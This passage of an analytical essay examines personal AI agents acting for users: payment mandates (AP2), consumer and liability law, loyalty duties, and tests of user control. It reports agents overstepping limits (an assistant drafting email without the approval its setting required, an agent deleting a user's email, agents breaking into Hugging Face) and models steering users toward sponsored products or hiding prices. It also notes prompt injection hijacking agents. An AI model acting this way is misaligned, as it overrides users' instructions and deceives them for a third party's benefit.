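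OpenAI tried a different method in 2025. For *Collective alignment*, it asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec. Where the two differed, it changed some passages of the Model Spec and declined to change others. In both projects, the company chose the questions and made the final decisions, so participants had only an advisory role.

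There are good reasons not to turn public preferences directly into rules. In the Moral Machine experiment, which collected about 40 million decisions from around the world, people tended to spare the young over the old. Germany's ethics commission had already rejected distinctions based on age because it considered every life equal. Developers can learn from a survey what most people would accept, but a minority harmed by the majority's choice needs protection that doesn't depend on the survey's result.

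### Should control be neutral about values?

Donati and colleagues want a system to serve every user's values equally, within whatever limits society sets, rather than favour some over others. They compare user control to a free press, which people value whatever the newspapers print, and they accept that the same software will empower people with opposite values. In their view, the law sets the limits, and stricter laws leave less room for a personal profile.

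The best argument for neutrality is that if an agent served only values its maker approved of, a company would be judging the lawful convictions of millions of people. Those with unusual religious or political views would probably lose most. A user who has to hide her reasons from her agent is also not in control of it. There may also be no agreed set of values for the company to apply, as the two groups in Anthropic's consultation showed.

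But readers can see what a newspaper has printed and argue with it, whereas someone who loses a place in a queue because of an agent's decision may never learn why. In one example, Donati and colleagues ask whether an assistant should offer its user's earlier appointment to a tattooed man in a wheelchair. A user might be happy to give way to people in wheelchairs unless they have tattoos or belong to a religion she dislikes. Discrimination law mostly binds employers, landlords and businesses, so it may well not cover whom a private person lets go first.

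At a counter, she would have to look at the man while keeping her place in line, and that might change her mind. An agent spares her that embarrassment, as the dial did for people who wanted a few more cents. It also applies her prejudice every time. If many users have similar profiles, the same people will always wait longest, even though each user has done little to them.

Neutrality is therefore easiest to defend for decisions whose drawbacks fall mainly on the user, such as buying ethical coffee, giving money away or refusing a pill. When an agent ranks other people, a designer has good reason to exclude criteria such as religion or ethnicity even where the law doesn't require it. Users can still choose to give way to no one, as long as they don't have the software single out people they dislike.

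Designers already make such exclusions. The shopping mall robot lets its users rank six conditions, including old age, disability and urgency. Users cannot rank people by religion or tattoos, because the researchers did not include those on the list. If designers published these lists, the people the software ranks could also object to what is on them.

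## Proving authority, undoing mistakes and assigning losses

Someone who objects to what an agent has already done needs evidence, a way to reverse the action, and somebody to cover the loss. Suppose a traveller tells her agent to buy a flight to Lisbon for under 300 euros, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for 340. She has lost 40 euros if she would have gone anyway, but she may lose all 340 if she would have stayed at home at that price. How much she gets back depends on what she signed, where the mistake happened and which country's law applies, and much of that law is unsettled.

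### What a mandate records

If the traveller only typed her request into a chat, the company that runs the agent holds the record, and the airline never saw it. A mandate is a verifiable record of what a person has authorised a system to do, within what limits and until when. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a detailed version for payments. Google created the protocol, AP2, as an open one, and the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is continuing work on the specification.

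An AP2 mandate is a small file with a digital signature, so anyone who checks it can detect later changes. A checkout mandate tells the airline what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate tells the card or wallet provider how much it may pay. Both start "open", as a list of conditions, and the agent "closes" them by filling in one specific purchase. For the flight, this would work as follows:

1. **Drafting.** The agent turns her request into conditions, such as a maximum of 300 euros, a list of acceptable airlines and an expiry time.
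2. **Signing.** A screen that no language model controls, called the trusted surface, shows her the conditions. She confirms them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the software signs the open mandates. They name the agent's cryptographic key, so another program can't use them.
3. **Choosing.** The agent finds a flight, and the airline signs a checkout that states the ticket and its price. The agent then signs the closed mandates. A code computed from the checkout ties the payment to that ticket.
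4. **Checking.** The card provider compares the payment with her conditions, and the airline does the same for the ticket. Both must use ordinary program code for this.
5. **Receipt.** The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts, whether they accept or refuse the purchase.

The 340-euro ticket should fail at the fourth step, because the card provider would refuse to release the payment. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page hijack an agent, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. The conditions limit the damage but don't ensure a good choice, so a hijacked agent could still buy her a terrible flight for 299 euros.

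### How the wrong ticket gets through

Under AP2, the 340-euro purchase requires another failure besides the agent's bad choice. The card provider might have skipped its check. The record would then show a limit of 300 and a payment of 340, which clearly favours the traveller. Or the agent might have drafted a limit of 350, perhaps to allow for luggage, and she signed without noticing. The mandate would then prove that she authorised a price she had told the agent not to pay. People approve most prompts, so her signature is better evidence of what was on the screen than of what she wanted.

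The documentation is inconsistent about units, which could cause a worse mistake. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, and one example writes 200 dollars as 20000, but another gives a limit of 100.50. A checker written to use euros instead of cents would treat her limit of 30000 cents (300 euros) as 30,000 euros.

A traveller can insist on a price more easily than on a refundable ticket. An earlier version of AP2 had a field for required refundability, but the conditions defined in version 0.2 cover merchants, items, amounts and dates, not refunds. Developers can add their own conditions, but a checker must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed. The airline can then ask the traveller to approve the purchase herself, which is safe but defeats the purpose of delegating it. The agent could instead list the product numbers of refundable fares, if it had them in advance.

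AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also lets one company fill several or all of the roles. In one arrangement, the company that supplies the agent also runs the trusted surface and signs the mandate with its own key. That mandate proves only that the company vouches for the user's approval, which is weak evidence in a dispute between the user and the company.

The signed receipts go to the agent and the payment companies, so she depends on one of them to show her a copy. AP2 specifies how to verify the mandates and receipts in a dispute, but leaves others to set the dispute procedure and decide how long the files must be kept. It can help establish what happened, but it doesn't determine who pays.

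### Cancelling a mandate

AP2 does not require mandates to expire, but its specification recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task. The sample mandates last one hour. That is long enough to book a flight today, but an instruction to buy one when the price drops may need to stay valid for weeks.

If the traveller changes her mind during those weeks, she needs to revoke the mandate. The AP2 documentation recommends, but does not require, that agents provide a way to manage active mandates, and it defines no message for telling the airline or card provider about a cancellation. Deleting the mandate in the app works if the agent then stops using it. If a hijacked agent has kept a copy, that copy still looks valid until it expires, and she may have to block the card.

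The *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking industry body BIAN, criticised AP2's first version for having no way to revoke an agent's authority while it was running. BIAN was promoting its own additional layer, but the criticism still largely applies to version 0.2. One solution is a register that every checker consults before accepting a mandate. Whoever ran the register could see when and where people shop, unless its designers hid this.

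### Agents that do not declare themselves

All of this assumes that the agent presents a mandate. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, proposes three checks for agents that do:

- **Who sent this?** Verify the signature of the company or person running the agent.
- **What did the person allow?** Check that the permission covers this exact action and that it has not expired or been cancelled.
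- **What are the service's own limits?** Apply spending caps, and ask the person again before anything unusual or irreversible.

If all three checks pass, the service acts and sends the person a receipt, so she can see, stop or challenge what the agent did in her name.

But many agents work inside the user's own browser or phone. The airline then receives the same cookies and account details as if the user were clicking, and bot-detection software can't detect what the user authorised. Loosemore therefore advises treating a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human pressed the button.

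Some companies have a reason to hide that their software is an agent, because a site that recognises it may block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its users, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the same permissions as the customer. The dispute is partly about whether such an agent needs the shop's consent as well as the customer's.

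For undeclared agents, Loosemore would safeguard the action itself with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo it. This is sensible, and it also protects people who make mistakes without an agent's help. But the confirmation has to reach the person, because an agent that controls the browser can click "yes" when "Are you sure?" appears there.

European payment law often provides a better check. For many online payments, the bank must ask the customer to confirm the amount and the recipient in a separate step, usually in its app. The traveller would then see "340 euros" before the money left her account. Banks can skip this step for payments they judge to be low-risk, and the check fails if the agent can also operate the banking app.

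Loosemore also doubts whether methods developed for payments will work for benefits, health or housing. Easy delegation can also make the right to contest a decision harder to exercise. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform for filing them. Some of those objections were presumably justified, but a procedure designed for a few hundred appeals may stop working for everyone when it receives thousands.

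### When the purchase binds the traveller

American law has for decades allowed software to make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed the terms. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 adds that a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

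Under the official comments to the 1999 act, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results. The drafters had preset programs in mind, but they foresaw that agents might one day act autonomously and left courts free to adapt. By default, then, the traveller is probably bound by the ticket purchase.

The act's protection against mistakes doesn't fit her case well, because her own agent made the mistake. The act can release an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct it, they report it promptly and they haven't benefited from the purchase. This would help someone who accidentally typed 11 tickets instead of 1 on an airline's website.

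The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024, addresses such surprises more directly. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

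An airline that sells a seat at its normal fare has no reason to suspect a mistake, so this exception would rarely help the traveller. It would help her more if the airline had received her 300-euro limit. AP2 puts the limit in the payment mandate, which goes to the card provider and the airline's payment processor, and not in the checkout mandate that the airline reads. This protects her, because an airline that knew she would pay 300 euros could charge her 299. But it also makes it harder to argue that the airline should have known about the mistake. A lawyer might say that the processor's knowledge counts as the airline's.

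Even an absurd price may not be enough to undo an automated trade. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in 2020, Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. The court looked at what the programmer on the winning side knew when he wrote the software. It found that he had not known of any mistake, and held that the exchange was wrong to reverse the trades. A seller would have much less reason to suspect a mistake if a program paid an extra 40 euros for an air fare.

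The traveller might have been better off with a human assistant. If she had told him to spend at most 300 euros, he would have had no actual authority to spend 340. The airline could generally have held her to the contract only if she had made it appear that he had that authority. Otherwise, it might have had a claim against him. Software, by contrast, has no money and can't owe damages. Busch (2026) notes in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that legal scholars have tried to apply the rules for human agents to AI, but that EU consumer law offers little specific guidance on how the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller should share the risk.

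The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, published model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. According to Busch, the rules combine design requirements for agents with contractual rights if something goes wrong, and require providers to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The traveller can't rely on these rules in court, but legislators can borrow from them.

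### Getting the money back

She could start with the airline. European consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover airline tickets. For certain flights to or from the United States, a US rule requires airlines to offer either a free 24-hour hold or free cancellation within 24 hours, if the customer books directly at least a week ahead. An agent that tells her about the purchase at once therefore protects her much better than one that sends a weekly summary.

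A different European rule does cover flights. Before ordering, a consumer has to acknowledge explicitly that she must pay, typically by clicking a clearly labelled button. If the seller doesn't arrange this, the order doesn't bind her. Busch considers it unclear whether an agent can acknowledge this for her. If only a human can, customers could back out of almost any purchase their agents made alone, and sellers would probably turn agents away. If an agent can, the button no longer gives the buyer a moment to reconsider.

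Next she could ask her bank for a refund. European law requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, and a signed limit of 300 euros is strong evidence that she did not authorise 340. An older refund right covers payments made through the seller, such as car hire deposits, where the customer authorised no exact amount and the charge is higher than they could reasonably have expected. This right may not help her, because the agent approved an exact amount and the bank could treat that as her approval.

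In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what consumers lose in many unauthorised transfers, but the CBA, a trade group for consumer banks, reports that it is uncertain how the Act applies to payments made by agents. The rules generally don't protect a customer who gave someone else her card or password, at least until she tells the bank to stop that person's access. Congress had no reason in 1978 to consider whether the rules treat a program like such a person.

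Her claim against the company behind the agent is also limited. Under European rules on digital services, an agent that ignores a price limit is arguably defective, so she could demand a repair, a price reduction or an end to the contract. These remedies apply to her subscription, while compensation for the ticket depends on national law. The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products sold from December 9, 2026. They provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses like hers.

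The table gives the most likely outcomes in Europe, though each leaves room for argument.

| How the 340-euro ticket got through | What the record shows | Who can reverse the purchase | Who probably pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The card provider didn't enforce her signed limit of 300 euros | A limit of 300 and a payment of 340 | The bank can refund an unauthorised payment | The bank or card provider |
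| The agent drafted a limit of 350 and she signed it | Authority to pay 340 | The airline, if it chooses | The traveller, unless the chat helps her prove a claim against the agent's provider |
| The agent used her browser and saved card without a mandate | An ordinary purchase, with her request only in the chat | The airline, if it chooses, or the bank if it accepts that she never authorised the payment | The traveller, at least at first |
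| Hidden text on a web page hijacked the agent | Possibly nothing, unless someone saved the page | The bank or a court | Unclear, since EU law has no specific rule against manipulating a consumer's agent |

### What the AI Act and data protection law cover

The EU's AI Act gives the traveller little protection. Its strictest duties, including human oversight, apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit or select job applicants, and normally not to software that books flights. The act's right to an explanation covers certain decisions that an organisation uses a high-risk system to make about a person. Someone who uses an agent privately does not have the duties of a "deployer".

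Two other parts of the act are more relevant. The first requires AI systems that deal directly with people to let them know they are dealing with AI, so a hotel clerk should learn that an agent is on the phone. This rule doesn't cover an agent that clicks through an airline's website, because the agent isn't dealing with a person. The second bans certain harmful forms of AI manipulation, but Busch calls this ban comparatively vague and untested for shopping agents.

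The 2026 amendments don't change this much. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like those that assess credit. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) reports that the European Parliament completed its plenary action on the changes in mid-June. The delay doesn't affect a flight purchase, because the high-risk duties never covered it.

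The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Lawmakers wrote this rule with institutions' decisions in mind. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, gives the example of a company's agent that denies a refund, a decision the customer may find hard to contest. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), which summarised the forum's paper, stresses that human involvement in significant decisions must be more than rubber-stamping.

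A purchase by the traveller's own agent also has a legal effect on her, so the restriction might apply to the company that runs the agent. But the GDPR allows such decisions with explicit consent, or when a contract requires them, and a user who delegates bookings has probably met one of these conditions. The Commission has proposed making it easier for companies to use the contract exception. The traveller could still demand that a human at the company review the decision. That person might agree that the agent was wrong, but couldn't cancel her contract with the airline.

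### Divided loyalty

A mandate can't show whether the agent chose the flight for the traveller's benefit. Suppose one airline offers a suitable seat for 270 euros and pays no commission, and another offers a similar one for 295 euros and pays the agent's provider 5%. If the agent picks the more expensive ticket, the provider earns 14.75 euros and the traveller pays 25 euros more, even though every signature is valid and the price is under her limit.

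In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when a company's interest in promoting a sponsored product conflicts with the user's interest. Most of the models put the company first in many of the situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up sponsored alternatives 94% of the time, and Qwen 3 Next concealed prices in unfavourable comparisons 24% of the time. These percentages are results for individual models in specific tests, not averages, and newer models may behave differently.

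People rarely notice when an agent steers their choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of the e-books in a catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose one, using either a search engine or a conversational agent. People who used search chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, barely more than if they had picked at random. People whom the agent tried to persuade chose one 61.2% of the time. Labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect, and when the model had instructions to hide its intent, fewer than 10% of people detected it.

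Those participants made the final choice themselves. Someone whose agent also completes the purchase may never see the alternatives, so she has even less chance of noticing.

An agent can also favour a seller without earning a commission. Microsoft researchers simulated a market (*Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) in which agents acting for customers strongly favoured the first offer they received. Responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Whoever controls the order in which offers arrive could exploit this bias without paying the agent's provider.

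The profile makes the conflict worse, because an agent that knows a traveller's calendar, income and past purchases can tell when she is desperate to fly, and a seller would pay for that information. Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", the practice of setting each person's price by what a company knows about them.

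Leaving such a provider can be difficult. Under the GDPR, the traveller can see and correct the personal data in her profile. She can also transfer the data she provided, including records of her activity, to a competitor, but European regulators' guidance says this right doesn't cover what the company inferred from those records. After three years, the inferences may be the most useful part. A rival agent would have to learn for itself that she avoids early flights except when visiting her mother. Whoever owns the agent, she should at least be able to export the whole profile, with its rules and exceptions, in a form another agent can use.

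### A duty of loyalty

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wants to make agents legally loyal to their users. Under the June 2026 discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), an agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Nor may it use the user's data for advertising or profiling, or pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. It must keep real-time records that the user can request. Users can't waive these duties, even by accepting terms of service.

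In return, large platforms would have to let registered agents act for their users on fair terms. The draft would also require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to ensure that users can easily revoke a delegation and that the platform learns promptly when they do. AP2 lacks such a mechanism.

An agent that paid 340 euros despite a limit of 300 would have acted against its user's directions, but the bill might not help the traveller. The draft covers agents that deal with platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, so many airlines' own websites may be too small to qualify. It also makes the provider answerable for a "pattern or practice" of violations, which a single ticket over the limit wouldn't be. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the bill as introduced doesn't settle when an agent can bind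 its user, or who bears the loss when it exceeds its authority.

The wording on self-dealing may also be too weak. If two airlines charge the same price and the agent picks the one that pays it a secret commission, the user suffers no obvious detriment. A strict duty of loyalty would still forbid the commission, because the user can't easily prove that a third, better flight existed.

Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to strain services funded by advertising and push providers towards subscriptions, which may leave people who can't pay without a loyal agent. The firm also asks whether compulsory access would give attackers more ways into the platforms. That worry is reasonable after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, but the bill lets platforms set security standards and block malicious agents.

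Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026. The U.S. Senate referred it to its commerce committee, where it was still pending when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and someone would have to reintroduce it.

### Holding companies liable under existing law

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that in September 2026 Ferguson compared agents to tools and said that whoever uses them remains responsible for what they do. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Within days, news reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR, partly over agents that had acted outside their test environments.

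This approach works well when a company's own agent harms a customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Ferguson's comparison works less well for a personal agent, because the traveller is the one who told the tool what to do. Taken literally, it would make her responsible for the ticket. The FTC could still pursue the provider for advertising a spending limit that didn't work, or for concealing commissions. But the FTC chooses its own cases, consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, and the agency's priorities change. In 2025, under Ferguson, it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because it now considered the order legally unfounded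 and a burden on innovation.

### Rewriting consumer law

In a paper for the think tank CERRE, Busch prefers to adapt European consumer law step by step. He would first clarify whether agents' contracts are valid, how an agent can acknowledge an obligation to pay, and how the law protects agents from manipulation. An agent that buys without asking would face stricter design rules than one whose user confirms each purchase, and might need a "circuit-breaker" that goes back to the user for approval above a certain amount. Providers might also have to ensure "loyalty by design" and disclose commercial relationships.

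He also proposes "compliance by protocol", which means building legal duties into the technical standards that agents use. This could help with AP2's missing condition on refunds, for example. If the law required every fare to carry a machine-readable refund status, and every checker to interpret it, the traveller's agent could reliably exclude non-refundable tickets.

The drawback is that companies writing the protocols would gain influence over what consumer rights mean in practice. Busch concedes that lawmakers can't do this well until it is clearer which protocols will prevail. His case for disclosure also looks weaker after the e-book experiment, in which labels made no significant difference. A ban on commissions would be simpler to enforce than a duty to explain them, but it would raise the price of agents that depend on commissions.

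CERRE's series received support or input from several of its members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have commercial interests in these rules. CERRE states that its research is independent, and some of the proposals would constrain those companies. Busch expected the European Commission to propose the Digital Fairness Act in the third quarter of 2026 and hoped it would close the most urgent gaps.

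### Agents that users own

A user can avoid a provider's conflicts of interest by running the agent herself, as people do with OpenClaw. She keeps her profile on her own computer, and nobody earns a commission unless she allows it. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, hopes truly independent agents could counterbalance the large platforms by helping people get around manipulative designs and find the best deals.

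A user who owns the program may not be independent, because the language model usually comes from a company, and the model's training may favour certain products in ways she can't detect. She also has to secure the software, which is difficult even for experts, as Yue found when OpenClaw deleted her email. Warner's June draft counts a person who runs her own agent as a provider, so she would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use the platforms' special interfaces. An exemption for people who act only for themselves would fix that.

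Ownership also affects who pays for mistakes. If the traveller's own agent buys the 340-euro ticket, she can still complain to the airline and the bank, but there may be no agent provider to sue. Most people might do better with an agent from an independent company that charges a flat fee, takes no commissions and insures its users against purchases outside their mandates. Its insurer would have a financial reason to make sure the limits work.

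## Testing whether the person is in control

An insurer that covers purchases outside a mandate needs to know how often an agent's limits fail, and so does anyone choosing an agent for an elderly parent. They can't learn this from the settings screen, because an agent may not follow its settings. Claude created an email draft without asking even under its "Needs approval" setting. Users' sense of control may not be a reliable measure either, since participants in Yan's experiment felt about equally in control regardless of how much overreach their group let through.

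According to *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a user who decides whether to use something an AI has made does not necessarily control the action that follows. For example, she may approve the text of an email without knowing that the agent will send it to forty people. The paper therefore also examines whether users can revise a direction they gave earlier.

### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where people feared that a machine could kill someone and nobody could fairly be held responsible. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later set out two conditions for meaningful control. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) develops these conditions into properties that engineers can work with.

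The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature, not the humidity. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to properly understand, both technically and morally, what it does and what it may cause.

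Both conditions can hold while the user has no control. When Xcel locked its customers' thermostats, they responded to the utility's reasons, and its engineers presumably understood the devices well. When a user delegates a decision, the system therefore has to respond to her own reasons, and she has to understand it well enough to answer for what it does. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly say that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system.

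A tester can check whether software tracks a user's reasons by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a user's profile favours giving way to elderly people. The tester presents the queue software with an 80-year-old and then, with everything else the same, a 30-year-old. The decision should change. Next, the tester changes something the user doesn't care about, such as a commission for the software's maker. The decision should stay the same. If it changes in both tests, the software is following someone else's reasons as well as the user's.

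To check tracing, the tester can describe ten situations to the user and ask what her agent would do in each. If her predictions are no better than those of a stranger who knows only the default settings, she doesn't understand her agent. The tester can also pick actions from the log and ask her which of her instructions led to each one. An action fails the check if it traces back only to a default she never saw.

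Some test cases should be tasks that the agent ought to leave to the user. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want developers to define both the morally loaded situations in which a system should operate and the situations it can technically handle. For example, an agent may be able to write a letter of condolence, but its user may still want it to hand the task back.

### Five tests, in order

A fuller procedure uses five tests to follow a delegated decision from the person's profile to what happens after the decision is made. Nobody seems to have run all five on a consumer agent.

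| Test | Measure | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Does the system do what the profile says? | Share of paired cases in which the decision changes when it should and stays the same when it should | Opposite profiles lead to the same decision |
| 2. Does it stay within its limits? | Share of forbidden actions that go through, and share of permitted actions that the system blocks | A forbidden action that is hard to undo goes through |
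| 3. Does the person notice errors? | Share of planted errors she catches, compared with the share of correct actions she rejects | She rejects errors hardly more often than correct actions |
| 4. Does a stop or revocation take effect? | Time and number of actions between her order and the agent's last action | The agent starts a new action after the order |
| 5. Can she undo the result? | Share of the changes she can reverse, and the time and money it costs her | Something remains that the system had described as reversible |

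The first two tests need only software and a dummy account. The first checks whether the agent follows the profile, not whether the profile is accurate.

The second test takes many attempts, because an agent that breaks no limits in *n* independent attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean attempts that is 3%, so an agent that meets 20 such situations a day might still break a limit every other day. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 clean attempts in situations like those the agent will meet in use.

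Tests of user control should include pressure from companies that want something from the user. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests 17 open-weight models as personal agents on platforms with their own aims, and varies one pressure at a time. The platforms' requests for data and the users' consent rules mattered more than the order of the options. The models did worse than a simple rule-based agent, and adding a checklist or a firewall closed only a small part of the gap. The most faithful models were also the least intrusive, so an agent can respect its user's rules without pestering her.

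An update can invalidate earlier test results. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) presents a demonstration in which a user lets a productivity assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, the platform adds two tools, one that sends email and one that tracks her behaviour. Without a check, the assistant can use both immediately, as if she had agreed to them when she signed up. To prevent this, the demonstration compares each tool with a record of the categories she accepted and leaves new categories off until she approves them. A tester should therefore repeat the second test after every update that adds tools.

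The third test needs real people and measures *q*, the user's chance of catching an error, as Anthropic's experiment with planted commands did. The planted errors should come late in a session as well as early, because of approval fatigue.

To test the worst case, the tester should give the stop order from a phone while the agent is deleting files and its helper agents are running. Yue's agent would have failed this test. After revoking a mandate, the tester also has to check whether old sessions and any copies of the mandate still work. Published measurements of revocation and undo in personal agents are hard to find, even though users need these controls once something has gone wrong.

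For the last test, the tester records the state of the accounts before the agent acts and compares it with their state after the action is undone. An airline may refund a flight in full but still keep the passenger's passport number.

Together, the results show which weakness matters most. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 50 wrong. Its limits stop 30 of the errors, and the user notices 5 of the other 20 and undoes 4. That leaves 16 lasting errors, and she knows about only one of them. Being able to undo every error she notices would only reduce the 16 to 15, while noticing 10 errors and undoing the same proportion as before would reduce it to 12.

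These tests cover single actions and tasks. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes also checking over a longer period whether repeated help leaves the user more or less able to act independently. A tester could have the user do a few of the tasks without the agent when she starts using it, and again a year later.

### Empowerment as a measure of influence

Some researchers have looked for a single number that would show how much influence a person has, whatever she happens to want. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed one, which they called empowerment. It measures how much someone's actions can affect later states of the world, and they defined it as a channel capacity, the most information that a channel can carry. The person's actions are the input to the channel and the later state is the output:

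*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S′* | *s*), where *I*(*A*; *S′* | *s*) = *H*(*S′* | *s*) − *H*(*S′* | *A*, *s*)

Here *s* is the present state, *A* the person's actions and *S′* the later state. *H* is uncertainty in bits, so *n* equally likely outcomes have an uncertainty of log₂ *n*. The formula subtracts the uncertainty an observer has about the outcome after learning what the person did from the uncertainty the observer had before. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the person could use to choose actions.

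Suppose a heating panel has two buttons, one that brings the house to 17 degrees by evening and one that brings it to 21. If the resident presses each half the time, an observer who doesn't know which one she pressed has 1 bit of uncertainty about the evening temperature. Learning which one she pressed removes that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. With four buttons for four different temperatures, each pressed equally often, it is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

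The number of buttons alone doesn't determine her empowerment. If two of the four buttons lead to the same temperature, she can reach only three outcomes, and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the utility locks the panel, her empowerment is zero. A two-button panel that does the opposite of what she pressed one time in ten gives her about 0.53 bits.

### From a lunar lander to coding assistants

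An assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment doesn't have to guess their goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) first tested this in a simulated grid where a person was trapped by four blocks and a robot could free her. A robot that inferred her destination from a short list always succeeded if the list contained the right place, but only 55% of the time if it didn't. The robot that maximised empowerment always succeeded, but she took an average of 4.8 steps to arrive, compared with 2.6 with the other robot when its list contained the right place.

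Twenty people then played *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands but wasn't told where the flags were. People landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one trained with an added small bonus for empowerment, mainly because the second copilot kept the craft steadier.

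Channel capacity is slow to calculate, so the program instead based the bonus on how widely the final positions varied across ten simulated random continuations of the flight. Because of this substitution, the result supports the general idea more than the formula. Players rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. Hovering kept almost every position within reach, but the override prevented the pilot from landing.

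*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models by training a coding assistant to write the obvious part of a program and stop where the programmer has a choice to make. The training examples came from existing programs, with a language model estimating how predictable each continuation was. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation that was still predictable enough.

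Eighteen people tried the trained assistant on programming problems, along with an untrained version that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time, and 78% said they would rather use the trained one. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the untrained version's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted roughly 17 from it and 21 from the untrained version. They seem to have cared more about being interrupted less than about how much code the assistant wrote.

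The method looks for points where the next piece of text is hard to predict. This unpredictability is only an upper limit on how much the text can influence the program. A variable's name, for example, may be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. The study also covered only competition-style problems. An agent that books travel would need to recognise that the choice of airport is worth stopping for, even if most people choose the same one.

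Empowerment can also describe the agent rather than the user. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) treats empowerment as an indicator of an agent's capability, and Ellis and colleagues report that it correlated highly with task performance. A high score on that measure gives no information about the user's control, so a vendor who advertises "empowerment" should specify whether the term refers to the agent or the user.

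### Why more options can mean less control

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that channel capacity has no clear connection to whether people can reach their goals. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove how far channel capacity can diverge from people's ability to reach their goals.

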